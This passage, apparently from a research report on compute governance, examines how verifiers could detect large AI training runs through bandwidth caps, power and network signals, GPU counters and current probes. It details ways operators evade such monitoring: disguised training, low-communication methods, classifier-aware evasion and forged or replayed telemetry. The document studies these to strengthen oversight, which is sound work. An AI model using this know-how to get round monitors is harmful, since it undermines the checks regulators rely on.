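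Training methods that communicate less would narrow this gap, so Scher and Thiergart assumed that a determined operator could exchange gradients 100 times less often and compress them 100-fold. That reduces the required bandwidth to about 13 MB/s. They suggest a cap of 1 megabit per second (125 KB/s), which would make even this kind of training about 100 times slower but still leave room for inference tokens. Pipeline parallelism wouldn't get around the cap, because in their example a pod could pass on the activations of only 12.5 tokens a second, or 1,250 with 100-fold compression, while Llama's training processed 2.6 million.

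The cap would restrict inference more than these figures suggest. Scher and Thiergart count only the tokens. At their rate of 8,000 output tokens a second per pod, the 200 bytes of formatting per token that Cankaya and colleagues describe would take up 1.6 MB/s, 13 times the cap, so the operator would have to add the formatting outside the pod. Prefill and decode would have to share a pod, because the cache for one 10,000-token prompt would take about seven hours to move between pods. Services that spread a model's experts over more than 128 chips would not work. Image and video generation might also exceed the limit. Loading Llama's weights would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest a switch that occasionally allows fast transfers, for example once every 48 hours.

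The cap would not prevent training inside a single pod. At 40% of their rated speed, 128 H100s would need about six years to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but they could easily fine-tune an existing model. The cap also would not slow down a developer who uses most of the computation to generate training data, since that is inference. The operator could try to bypass the cap with hidden radio links, so Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing pods in metal cages that block radio signals. A state that left the treaty could put the fast cables back.

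### Training that rarely communicates

The assumption that replicas must exchange gradients in every iteration has weakened since 2023, when researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. DiLoCo divides the chips into K islands, each with a full copy of the model. All islands start from the same weights θ, and each trains on its own data for H iterations without contacting the others, ending with weights θᵢ. The islands then average their changes,

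g = (1/K) Σ (θ − θᵢ),

and a second optimiser uses g to update the shared weights, from which the next round starts. This cuts the total traffic roughly H-fold, although the islands still send everything at once at the end of a round.

Later versions reduce the traffic further or spread it out. Lidin and colleagues trained Covenant-72B over ordinary internet connections with SparseLoCo, a method also described in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025). Each island sends only the largest changes, rounded to two bits each, and adds the rest to its next update. Up to 20 islands contributed to each round, most of them with eight GPUs. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes a method that splits the model into 24 fragments and synchronises one per iteration in the background,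 so no island has to wait for the others. Douillard's *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026) reports that the team used this method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The newest variant, described in *LACCO* by Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues (2026), keeps two sets of weights so that chips can train from one while the network carries updates for the other.

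| Run or method | Largest model | Communication between islands | Quality | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion parameters | Every 100 iterations, at 8-bit precision | 32.7% on the knowledge test MMLU, against 41.7% for Llama 2 7B | Lidin and colleagues |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Every 30 iterations, compressed 146-fold | 67.1% on MMLU, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B; 80.6% against 84.3% on the reasoning test HellaSwag | Lidin and colleagues |
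| Decoupled DiLoCo | 12 billion | 0.84 instead of 198 gigabits per second, in a simulation with eight data centres | 64.1% on average, against 64.4% for ordinary training | Douillard |
| LACCO | 0.5 billion | Runs entirely in parallel with computing | Lower error than earlier methods that overlap the two | Kopyshevskiy and colleagues |

Of the two large comparisons, Google's is better controlled because the team trained the same models both ways. They found no consistent loss of quality up to 9 billion parameters. Covenant-72B is much larger, but the models it was compared with used different data, and Llama 2 70B was trained on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B's training run was also small by regulatory standards. At six operations per parameter per token, it took about 5 × 10²³ operations, a twentieth of the EU's threshold.

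*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that the less often the islands communicate, the further their weights drift apart and the less useful the average becomes. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) estimates that training to 10²⁵ operations over 100-megabit connections would cost about three times as much as training in one place, an expense that a state wanting to break a treaty might well accept.

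These results have led some researchers to doubt that network restrictions can work. Ansari cites a warning by Ramiah and colleagues that the usefulness of such restrictions is "increasingly questionable" now that large-scale training can run on a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. This is a strong objection to loose limits, but Scher and Thiergart's cap already allows for a 10,000-fold reduction, and Covenant-72B achieved about 2,200-fold relative to 16-bit gradients. Its compression settings imply that each island uploaded about 2 GB per round. At 1 megabit per second, the upload would take more than four hours, and downloading the updates of 19 other islands more than three days, compared with 20 minutes of computing. To keep working for those three days, the islands would have to train for about 7,500 iterations between exchanges. Scher and Thiergart cite good results with 500, in a model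 of only 150 million parameters. A cap this strict would therefore still severely slow the best published methods, though better compression could change that.

### What is left to observe

Low-communication training is harder to detect for a verifier who only observes traffic. Chips within each island still exchange data in every iteration, but in Covenant-72B's eight-GPU islands this traffic could stay inside a single server, where only taps next to the chips would detect it. Such taps would require redesigned hardware. Decoupled DiLoCo's islands can be much larger, so ordinary training traffic would still pass between servers.

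Traffic between islands no longer stands out by its volume. The 0.84 gigabits per second in Google's simulation is about 105 MB/s, half of what the hypothetical service generating a million tokens a second would send to its users. The traffic also doesn't always show which islands are working on the same job. Covenant-72B's islands uploaded their updates to commercial cloud storage and downloaded the others' from there, so a method that groups chips by direct contact would have treated each island as a separate job. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces the exact exchange among all islands with approximate mixing, which would make the pattern even less distinct.

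Regular timing may still reveal a training run. Covenant-72B's islands repeatedly computed for 20 minutes and then communicated for about 70 seconds, sending updates whose size depended on the model and the compression. INTELLECT-1 computed for 38 minutes and then paused for more than eight minutes. Such pauses might show up in power readings as well as in traffic, but methods like LACCO are designed to remove them, and Decoupled DiLoCo replaces the bursts of traffic with a steady stream of fragments.

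A training run that spans several sites has to send updates between them, and the hashing that Cankaya and colleagues propose would record those updates at the site boundaries. The verifier could then pick out an encrypted 2 GB transfer and require the operator to show which declared work had produced it, without having to recognise the transfer as training traffic.

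## Workloads that resemble both training and inference

Power and network traffic differ most between a large pretraining run and a service that answers users' questions. Much of an AI cluster's work is neither. Some training consists mostly of inference, and inference can run as steadily as training. A rule may also permit small training runs that look like the large ones it restricts.

### Reinforcement learning

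Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own answers. Developers use it after pretraining, especially for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle that starts with the rollout, in which the model gets a batch of tasks and writes several answers to each. A checking program or another model scores the answers, and the training software updates the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model then answers the next batch of tasks with the new weights.

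*Jet-RL* (2026) divides this cycle into decode, prefill and training. Writing the answers is mostly decode. Running finished answers through a model again, to score them or calculate each token's probability, resembles prefill. Only the training stage has a backward pass and an optimiser update.

Generation usually takes most of the cycle, and its share grows with the length of the answers. Gholipour and colleagues measured 49% on a workload with fairly short answers and 58% on a version with longer reasoning. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports 58 to 71% for a model with 7 billion parameters, and *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports 65 to 72%. In *History Rhymes* (2025), the share was 84% for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model when answers could reach 16,000 tokens, and over 95% when they could reach 32,000 or more.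 In *What Broke & Why* (2026), however, updates took about as long as the rollout.

Generation can take up most of the time in an RL run while contributing a minority of the operations that a legal threshold counts. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it, because training adds a backward pass that requires twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. If the system trains once on every token it generates, generation accounts for about a quarter of the operations. The share rises if the system discards many answers.

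### Separate chips for generating and updating

*Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang, 2026) compares several ways that RL systems divide this work between chips. In a colocated system, the same chips alternate between generating answers and updating the model. A disaggregated system has a separate pool of chips for each task. In a synchronous disaggregated system, one pool waits while the other works. In an asynchronous one, both pools work at once, and the training pool updates the model using answers from a slightly older version of it.

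Asynchronous systems with separate pools are in practical use. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using one to train that language model, and *RollArt* (2025) and *Miles v0.1* (2026) describe others. The generating pool can be larger than the training pool. An experiment in *OrchestrRL* (2026) used 40 GPUs for generation and 32 for training.

On a colocated system, a power sensor would record a much slower cycle than in pretraining. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts* reports that each rollout took 100 to 134 seconds without acceleration and each training stage took about 31 seconds. With the remaining stages, a full cycle lasted 2 to 3.5 minutes, so a five-minute window would hold only one or two full cycles. The training stage may contain several ordinary iterations, but a detector that looks for their rhythm would find it only during that stage.

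The rollout is recognisable too, because power should fall as fewer answers remain in progress. *EfficientRollout* describes a batch in which half the answers were complete within 10 seconds and 99% within 30, but the last took 123. In *History Rhymes*, the first GPU to finish sat idle for about 76% of the rollout. A public service would give idle GPUs new requests. This pattern could indicate RL, though any job that processes prompts in fixed batches could produce it.

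With separate pools, each sensor measures only part of the cycle. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the average power per GPU at each stage of building the Olmo 3 language models on a cluster of H100s.

| Stage | Do these chips update weights? | Average power per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Yes | 620–649 W |
| Supervised fine-tuning, on example answers | Yes | 560–660 W |
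| Direct preference optimisation, on pairs of better and worse answers | Yes | 272–361 W |
| RL, generating pool | No | About 600 W (estimate) |
| RL, training pool | Yes | 130–220 W |

A verifier who took high power as the sign of training would misclassify both RL pools. The generating chips drew almost as much power as in pretraining. The training chips were idle about 75% of the time, because generating a batch took roughly eight times as long as training on it. For the larger reasoning model, the generating pool accounted for 71% of the GPU-hours in the RL stage. The contrast between the pools would be weaker in a system like the one in *What Broke & Why*, where generation and training take about the same time.

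The training pool still performs optimiser updates, so a probe on one of its chips could detect them if it recorded at the right moments. A facility meter would detect them less easily, because they come in short bursts from a minority of the chips. Kimpson and colleagues designed their detector for steady, synchronous iterations and did not test it on runs without them. Detectors are therefore prone to miss RL even when nobody is trying to hide it.

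A sensor on the generating pool would record inference. Morrison and colleagues call this work "functionally identical" to large-scale deployment, and Gholipour and colleagues note that it often uses the same software as public services. In an asynchronous system, the main remaining difference is that the generating pool keeps receiving new weights. In *Miles v0.1*, generation pauses only to install them. *When Shards Fly* (2026) describes a common method in which both pools stop until every generating server has all the new weights.

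The pause while weights are transferred may be too short to help identify the workload. *What Broke & Why* measured 0.019 seconds for a 27 GB transfer over fast links, less than 0.2% of the cycle. A facility meter that takes ten readings a second would probably miss it. At 100 GB/s, a typical speed between servers, the same transfer would take about 0.27 seconds. Some systems avoid most of the pause by loading weights in the background.

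A network tap has a better chance of telling the two apart, because an ordinary inference service loads weights when it starts or changes models, not every few minutes. But the frequent transfers can be made smaller. Gholipour and colleagues list a method that makes synchronisation about seven times faster by exploiting the fact that fewer than 2% of the weights change in each step.

Ordinary energy saving can make the power readings even more ambiguous. Sharma and colleagues found that lowering the chips' clock speeds cut GPU energy per training token by up to 28%, with almost no loss of overall speed. Separate pools benefited most, since waiting chips can run slowly. In all four tests of their automatic controller on asynchronous systems, it slowed only the training pool. An operator who wanted a lower electricity bill could therefore make the chips that update weights look even less like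 those in a pretraining run.

### Bulk inference

Bulk or offline inference processes a set of prompts with no user waiting for the answers. Developers use it to evaluate models and generate synthetic training data. Like a large training run, it can keep chips busy for long periods with little external network traffic and no daily cycle.

Offline inference also draws about as much power as training. *WattGPU* (2026) tested 42 language models and found that offline inference kept most GPUs close to their rated power, whichever model they ran. Assuming rated power gave a median error of 4.4%. Vercellino and colleagues also expected offline inference to draw close to rated power, and live serving to draw less on average but vary more. A detector that relies on steady, high power would therefore tend to misclassify offline inference as training.

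A regular rhythm can also make inference look like training. Kimpson and colleagues warn that bulk evaluation may repeat its forward passes in a training-like cycle. In inference tests by Wang and colleagues that kept a fixed number of requests running, the power pattern repeated every 6.9, 4.2 or 2.8 seconds, depending on the type of GPU. The slowest cycle is close to the 6.2-second iteration in Scher and Thiergart's example of Llama 3.1 405B, and the fastest falls within the range that Kimpson and colleagues use for fine-tuning.

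This problem should be worse for a sensor on one server than for a facility meter, because the cycles of separate copies of a model partly cancel in the facility's total. The cycles would stay synchronized only if prompts took similar amounts of time to process or the software started each batch on all copies at once.

### Dedicated prefill servers

When a service runs prefill and decode on separate machines, the prefill servers never run decode, the low-power stage that makes inference easier to recognise. According to *From Servers to Sites*, prefill raises a GPU to 80–90% of its rated power, compared with 40–60% for decode. A verifier who judged servers by average power could flag the prefill servers as training and clear the decode servers, although both handle the same requests.

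Under sustained load, a prefill server alternates between processing prompts and sending the resulting caches to the decode servers, much as a training chip alternates between computing and exchanging gradients. Kimpson and colleagues therefore list prefill pools among the permitted workloads that could cause false alarms in their detector. A detector that requires evidence of an optimiser update should raise fewer of these false alarms than one that relies on power level or rhythm.

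Knowing how many servers the operator has assigned to each stage would help. Wang and colleagues fitted a model that estimates a service's total GPU power from its workload and these server counts. The average error was about 2.3% across the deployments they tested, though some of the same measurements were used to fit the model. Such an estimate could explain why a group of servers draws so much power, but a match would not prove that they were running only prefill.

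### Permitted fine-tuning and small training runs

An iteration of fine-tuning has the same stages as one of large-scale training, including the optimiser update. If a rule permits fine-tuning, a detector that correctly finds weight updates will still raise false alarms. A verifier who gets used to these alarms may then dismiss a restricted training run as fine-tuning.

How often power draw rises and falls doesn't reliably distinguish fine-tuning from training. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, fine-tuning's power pattern repeats 0.3 to 0.7 times a second, which overlaps with the range for training. Its swings are deeper than training's, but a meter measures the whole site, so a small fine-tuning job can produce the same change as a larger training job.

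The simulation includes four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs as permitted background jobs. Together they account for 10% of the peak power, whether the main workload is inference or a large training run. The detector's false-alarm rate of 1% therefore applies to a site where these jobs are a small part of the load, and may not hold for a site whose main permitted business is fine-tuning. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their detector would pick up permitted runs, and that the rhythm alone would not show how large a run was.

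A rule that distinguished between kinds of fine-tuning would be even harder to check from power draw. LoRA updates far fewer weights than full fine-tuning, but Wang and colleagues found that the two had similar power levels, iteration times and changes in power. In one comparison, LoRA paused more briefly to save checkpoints. LoRA should also produce much less gradient traffic, so a network tap is a more promising way to tell them apart than a power meter.

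Size is the clearest difference between permitted and restricted training. One supervised fine-tuning run for the larger Olmo 3 model took about 9,000 GPU-hours, compared with 1.05 million for its pretraining. But the chips draw about the same power during fine-tuning as during pretraining. A verifier would have to know how many chips a job uses and how long it lasts, and a five-minute recording doesn't show either.

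### Updating weights and contributing to a restricted run

A good enough sensor could detect whether a chip is updating weights. But whether the chip is contributing to a restricted training run is a legal question that depends on how the rule defines a run and what the operator does with the chip's output. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on pretraining but note that agreements may later have to cover post-training or inference.

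A workload can run inference and still be part of developing a model, as the synthetic data for Olmo 3 shows. Morrison and colleagues report that the developers generated the data on the Frontier supercomputer, using about 4.9 million GPU-hours, and trained the models on a separate cluster in Texas. They used the data for supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, and the work on Frontier also helped them choose the prompts for RL. The Frontier work caused an estimated 675 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, slightly more than the 647 tonnes from all the final training runs.

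A verifier with a perfect sensor on Frontier's chips would have correctly found that this job updated no weights. The job would fall outside a rule that counted only the operations that process training data and update weights, but its 4.9 million hours could matter a great deal under a rule that counted all the computation used to produce a model.

Under the broader rule, the verifier would also have to find out where the generated text went. The same job could evaluate a model, serve a customer or produce training data, and the chips would draw the same power in each case. The operator might not decide how to use the text until months later. Records that link the text to a later training run could show how it was used, and the hashes that Cankaya and colleagues propose to collect at a site's boundary might provide part of that link.

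## Experiments with the chip's own counters

A GPU's own counters need no added sensor, so they are the cheapest signal for a verifier, but also the easiest for an operator to falsify. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, assumed the readings had not been falsified and tested how much a verifier could learn from them, first about ordinary work and then about disguised training.

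### Nine counters, read once a second

The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, using up to eight GPUs in one server. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The ordinary training runs included image classifiers, small language models, LoRA fine-tuning and models of 7 to 70 billion parameters spread over several GPUs. Nearly half of the training runs (421) were disguised in some way. Most runs were short, averaging less than three minutes.

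Software read nine counters once a second: how busy the processor and the memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, the clock speeds of the processor and the memory, and the data sent and received over PCIe, the link between a GPU and the rest of its server. Reading them did not measurably slow the work. The counters contain no weights or training data.

The researchers then cut the recordings into overlapping 30-second windows and calculated 166 numbers, called features, for each window. Most features are simple statistics for one counter, such as its average, highest value and how much it varied. Some compare a counter with its value up to 20 seconds earlier, which reveals repeating patterns. Others combine counters, such as power relative to how busy the GPU is. Others measure how long the GPU sat idle and how quickly its memory use levelled off after the start.

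A random forest decided whether each window contained training by combining the results of 400 decision trees into a probability. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features. A simpler method that only adds up weighted features reached 89.8% accuracy, about eight percentage points less than the forest, so much of the information is in combinations of features.

One reading a second is too slow to track iterations at their usual pace, so the classifier has to rely on slower patterns and on relationships between counters. Some of these appear only at the start of a run. For example, a verifier who began recording midway through a weeks-long run would not see memory use level off.

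Rahman and Tajdari also tested whether arithmetic intensity could distinguish training from inference without tracking changes over time. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory, and it is usually high in training. But 101 of 286 inference set-ups on an H100, including prefill and image classification in large batches, fell within the range for training. For practical use, the researchers propose a two-stage classifier. The first stage separates AI from other work using all the features. The second separates training from inference using only the shape of the signals over time, without their absolute levels, so that it does not depend on how much power a particular chip draws.

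### Accuracy on ordinary work and unfamiliar chips

The classifier labelled 98.2% of windows correctly. It detected 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Shortening the windows to five seconds made almost no difference.

Rahman and Tajdari present these figures as a baseline for undisguised work, but the test used 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so it must have included nearly all the disguised ones. On ordinary work alone, the classifier made no errors on new runs, and it averaged 97.6% when the researchers left each program out of its training data in turn. The permitted runs were all ordinary, so the false alarms in the larger test came from honest inference and other honest work. Learning to recognise training that resembles inference probably made the classifier flag more inference too.

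A false-alarm rate of 3.06% is high for continuous monitoring, because with one decision every 30 seconds it would produce about 88 false flags per chip per day. Waiting for several suspicious windows, as Kimpson's monitor does, would help little if most errors came from a few inference programs that the classifier misjudges every time. Rahman and Tajdari note that a regulator looking for secret training would probably accept even more false alarms to miss fewer runs.

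The classifier remained accurate on unfamiliar hardware. When trained on eight GPU models and tested on the ninth, it scored 100% for eight of the nine models and at least 99.4% for the B200. These scores are higher than the 98.2% for the whole collection because its training data included many of the same programs running on other chips. Accuracy on new hardware depended on variety in the training data. Classifiers trained on a single consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre GPUs, worse than guessing between two equally common answers.

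The permitted work was also narrower than that of a real site. The inference runs did not include serving many users at once, which is mostly what a large inference cluster does, and the ordinary training runs did not include reinforcement learning. Every test ran on a single server, so the results provide no direct evidence about a cluster of thousands of chips.

### Finer distinctions between workloads

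Earlier research had shown that counters can reveal which type of neural network a job involves. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) published recordings of 3,430 jobs from a university supercomputer, each labelled with one of 26 types of network. Some of these types were different sizes of the same design. The paper's best classifier, also a random forest, used one minute of readings from seven GPU sensors and identified the right network 93% of the time.

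That classifier used only 28 numbers per recording, which described how much each sensor varied and which sensors rose and fell together. On the first minute of a job, no method exceeded about 83%. Tang and colleagues suggest that jobs look alike at that stage because they are all loading and preparing data.

Every labelled job in this work was a training run, so the result shows only that different networks leave different traces while they train, although Rahman and Tajdari cite it as evidence that classifiers can separate AI from other computing. The test may also have been too easy, because a job on several GPUs contributed several recordings. If some of them went into the training data and others into the test data, the classifier had been trained on part of the job it had to identify. Rahman and Tajdari avoided this problem by keeping all the windows of a run together.

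*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* (2026) describes a smaller experiment with a different method, a check that learned only from recordings of Llama language models training on one GPU. The check measured how far a new recording's power pattern was from those examples. Training runs of Qwen, another family of language models, were close to the examples, while inference and the training of an image classifier were further away. Training runs of BERT, an older kind of language model, fell near the boundary. Such a check needs no examples of permitted work, but someone could evade it by disguising training so that its signal moves away from the examples in any direction.

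More detailed counters can help answer narrower questions, but with much more overhead. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used a profiler, a tool programmers normally use to find out why code runs slowly, to measure each small program that a GPU executes. The measurements were meant to check a model's size during inference, for instance to catch a cloud company that serves a smaller model than its customer paid for. The tests in the group's code repository, sept-usc's *Wave*, check whether the measurements can rule out a false claim about a model's size, including when an operator splits the model's layers into smaller pieces to make it look smaller.

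According to Rahman and Tajdari, this method identifies inference workloads with 87 to 93% accuracy but adds 1,200 to 5,300% to the running time, so a one-minute task would take 13 to 54 minutes. That is too slow for continuous monitoring, though a verifier could use a profiler for spot checks. The accuracy can't be compared with the 98.2% for telemetry, because that figure is for detecting training, which is a different task from telling models apart.

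### Five rounds of disguise

Rahman and Tajdari tested how well the telemetry classifier withstands deception. In each round, they designed disguises to fool the current classifier, then retrained it with those disguises among its examples, sometimes adding new features. They developed 20 families of disguise over five rounds.

After each round they also ran a leave-one-strategy-out test. They trained the classifier on ordinary work and all but one family of disguises, then measured how much of the omitted family it detected. This imitates a verifier who knows many disguises but meets an unfamiliar one.

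| Round | Type of disguise | Detected by the classifier from before the round | Detected after retraining, with that disguise left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the GPU looks | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory, or imitating other work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Mixing training with inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combining methods on one GPU | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Spreading disguised training over several GPUs | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
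| 5 | Exploiting knowledge of the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

Once a disguise was among the training examples, the classifier detected it 100% of the time in every round. This is because a forest of this kind can isolate the narrow combination of readings that one program produces, and another recording of the same program on the same kinds of chip falls within the same limits. A disguise that works differently produces other readings, which the classifier may not recognise. The 100% figure therefore applies only to an operator who reuses a method the verifier already has on record.

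The third round shows that training a classifier on some disguises may do little to help it detect others. The classifier trained on the disguises from the first two rounds detected 48 to 57% of the training mixed with inference, slightly less than the 52 to 60% detected by the original classifier, which had seen no disguises. Detection improved only after Rahman and Tajdari added features for total energy use and the link between power and memory, along with related examples.

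The leave-one-out results are somewhat optimistic. When one family of disguises was left out of the training data, similar ones often remained, since several of the multi-GPU disguises are versions of single-GPU ones. The researchers had also seen each disguise before they chose the features meant to catch it. For a verifier facing a new type of disguise, the third column of the table is a better guide than the fourth.

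Multi-GPU disguises are the most relevant to rules on large models, and the classifier detected at least 99.6% of each family of them. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this partly to the traffic that GPUs exchange when they train together. But the only traffic their nine counters measure is over PCIe, and in most multi-GPU data-centre servers the GPUs exchange data mainly over separate, faster links. The exchanges probably affected the classifier indirectly, through pauses in power draw and activity. The tests covered only four multi-GPU families, on servers with no more than eight GPUs.

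In the fifth round, the evader could examine the fourth-round classifier and arranged training to exploit its weaknesses. In the worst case, the classifier detected only 6% of this training. After retraining, it detected on average 87% of full fine-tuning and 43% of LoRA in families left out of the retraining. LoRA's small updates leave the weakest trace, though its figure comes from only three variants. The low LoRA figure is less of a concern for a rule on large pretraining runs than for a rule on fine-tuning.

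Rahman and Tajdari call this round a "disaster scenario for governance", comparable to a developer stealing the regulator's classifier. It may be the normal case between rival states, because a government is unlikely to accept accusations based on a detector it has not been allowed to inspect. The operator would therefore know how the detector works from the start, as Kimpson and colleagues assume in their simulation.

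A detection rate of 43% could still expose a long run if, like the overall accuracy, it applies to single windows. On a chip that runs permitted work, about 3% of windows would be flagged, so 43% over several days would clearly stand out. But the 43% is an average over three variants. One of them may escape detection nearly every time, and an operator would choose that one.

Rahman and Tajdari argue that slowing training down or mixing it with other work would be uneconomic for the largest models, but they do not report how much their disguises slowed training. They also built the disguises using only PyTorch, a standard programming framework. An operator who rewrote the low-level code that controls the chip might find disguises that slow training less or hide it better.

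### Why the headline figures differ

The paper's main percentages describe different tests, and only some of them concern disguises that the classifier had not seen.

| Result | What the classifier had learned from | What was new in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 98.2% accuracy | Ordinary work and all types of disguise | Other runs, often of the same programs |
| 97.6% accuracy | Ordinary work only | One ordinary program |
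| At least 99.4% accuracy | Work on eight GPU models | The ninth GPU model |
| 95.2% mean detection | Ordinary work and the other disguises | Each of the 18 families made without inside knowledge |
| 92.2% mean detection | The same | Each of all 20 families |
| 43–87% detection | The same | Each of the two families made with inside knowledge |

The two mean detection rates count each family equally, whether it has one variant or eleven, but an operator can choose the most effective disguise. Five of the 20 families stayed below 90%. Among the families made without inside knowledge, the lowest rate was 59%, for training that kept the GPU lightly loaded. The means also cover only training. Rahman and Tajdari do not report how often the same retrained classifiers wrongly flagged permitted work, so a high detection rate could have come with more false alarms than the 3.06% in the main test.

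### Forged and replayed readings

All these results assume that the counter readings are authentic. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that whoever controls the host server can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and that even the H100 has no sealed log of its own activity. If someone replays readings recorded during real inference, no improvement to the classifier would help, because the readings do come from inference.

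How serious this is depends on who is trying to evade detection. A customer who rents GPUs from a cloud company controls only the programs that run on them, and the company reads the counters. Rahman and Tajdari's results apply fairly directly to that case, which is the one Heim and colleagues had in mind. They could also help against a customer who divides a large run between several cloud companies, because catching this requires each company to recognise training on its own chips. A state that owns the data centre controls the whole software stack, including the software that reads the counters.

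Rahman and Tajdari accept the objection and reply that the chips would need tamper-resistant hardware. The monitor would have to read the counters by a route that the operator's software cannot alter. The hardware would sign each reading with a secret key and include a fresh random number from the verifier, so that an old recording would fail the check. The chip would also have to confirm that the monitoring software was genuine, because an operator could otherwise install a version that labels everything as inference. They argue that these protections would turn detecting training from a machine-learning problem into a hardware-security problem.

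The hardware problem may well be the harder of the two. NVIDIA's existing security features can protect and attest work on a GPU, but Ansari judges that they suit limited checks on single chips better than full training runs. He judges that using them for governance still requires research and development. Such schemes rely on secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor. Monfared and colleagues write that researchers have repeatedly broken these enclaves, including NVIDIA's version at low cost. NVIDIA does not claim to protect against advanced physical attacks, which a state could attempt for years on chips kept in its own buildings.

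An outside power meter offers a partial check on forged readings. Rahman and Tajdari connected a desktop computer to a metered plug for 49 of their runs. During ordinary work, each extra watt the GPU reported came with an extra 0.97 watts at the wall, so the power counter was accurate. Some disguises also made the computer's main processor work hard, which the GPU's counters could not show. The rest of the computer then drew 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 during ordinary AI and scientific work. An operator who forged the power readings would have to keep them consistent with the meter, which is harder than inventing them freely. However, having many chips behind one meter would make the comparison less precise.

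### Timing a chip that nobody trusts

Monfared and colleagues measure response time instead of using the counters. Their verifier sends the GPU a task, and the answer arrives late if the chip is busy with something else. The verifier also checks that the answer is correct, and random numbers in each task prevent the operator from preparing the answer in advance.

Three of the four tests keep the chip computing. One is a search for a number that satisfies a hard condition, similar to cryptocurrency mining. Another is a chain of steps that the chip must carry out in order. The third is a set of large matrix multiplications, which use the same arithmetic units as AI models. In each case, language models running on the same GPU delayed the answers. These tests also use power and slow down permitted work while they run.

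In the fourth test, the verifier fills most of the GPU's memory with random data (60 GB in the experiments on an H100) and requests a calculation that needs all of it at unpredictable times. An operator who had moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model would have to fetch it over the slower PCIe link. In the experiments, this delayed the answer by more than 0.35 seconds, enough to tell the two cases apart easily. When the researchers ran a 72-billion-parameter model on the chip, part of the data no longer fit in memory and the delay appeared.

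The memory test adds almost no computing load, but permitted work cannot use the memory it reserves. It is therefore better suited to confirming that a chip holds no large models than to monitoring a chip that is supposed to serve them.

None of the four tests separates training from inference. Monfared and colleagues ran them only alongside inference and left detection and false-alarm rates to future work. A late answer shows that a chip is busy or its memory is full, which is also true of a chip running declared inference. Another GPU of the same model can answer in place of the monitored one, so an operator with undeclared spare chips could pass the tests while the monitored chip was used for training.

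## Experiments with a current probe on one GPU

A sensor clamped to a GPU's power cable avoids the problem of forged counters because its readings never pass through the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp tested how much such a sensor could reveal by recording the current of one NVIDIA H200 NVL, a data-centre GPU, first while it ran ordinary work and then while it ran training disguised as inference.

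### What the coil senses

The sensor was a Rogowski coil, a thin, flexible coil of wire that closes into a loop around a cable. Current in the cable produces a magnetic field. When the current changes, so does the field, and the changing field induces a voltage V in the coil that is proportional to the current's rate of change:

V ∝ dI/dt.

An integrator circuit adds up this voltage over time to recover the shape of the current. The loop opens, so an inspector can fit it around a live cable without disconnecting anything.

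A steady current induces no voltage in the coil, so the coil cannot measure it. A chip drawing a constant 200 watts and one drawing a constant 600 watts would look the same. The probe in this experiment responded to changes that repeat from 34 times to 30 million times a second, so it also could not directly measure the rise and fall of current once per iteration.

Iterations still show up indirectly. A working GPU's current fluctuates rapidly, and the strength of these fluctuations differs between the phases of an iteration. Gargiulo and Kulp calculated this strength for every 2-millisecond slice of a recording. The resulting curve, called the envelope, falls when the fluctuations weaken. The "dip" that marks an optimiser update in these recordings is a period of weak fluctuations.

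The coil surrounded all the positive wires of the GPU's power cable. The probe does not measure the current that the GPU draws through the slot connecting it to the server, as Kimpson points out in the later study with the same type of probe and card.

### The ordinary recordings

Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 ordinary recordings, each five seconds long and sampled about 10 million times a second. Of these, 680 came from 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. Each model ran in four ways: inference, full fine-tuning, LoRA, and gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients of several small batches before making one update. They recorded each combination ten times and reloaded the model every time, so that nothing left on the chip from earlier work could affect the result. The other 250 recordings covered 25 non-AI workloads, including sorting, copying data, Fourier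 transforms and an idle GPU.

For each model, inference used the same batch size and text length as training, so the classifier could not rely on the size of the job. But the inference runs only did forward passes over whole sequences, as in prefill, and never generated an answer. This made the test harder in one way, because prefill is the part of inference that most resembles training. The test also left out the switching between prefill and decode that many chips do in a live service. Memory speed limits decode just as it limits the optimiser update, so this switching might produce periods of low power draw that resemble updates.

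### Sorting the recordings in two stages

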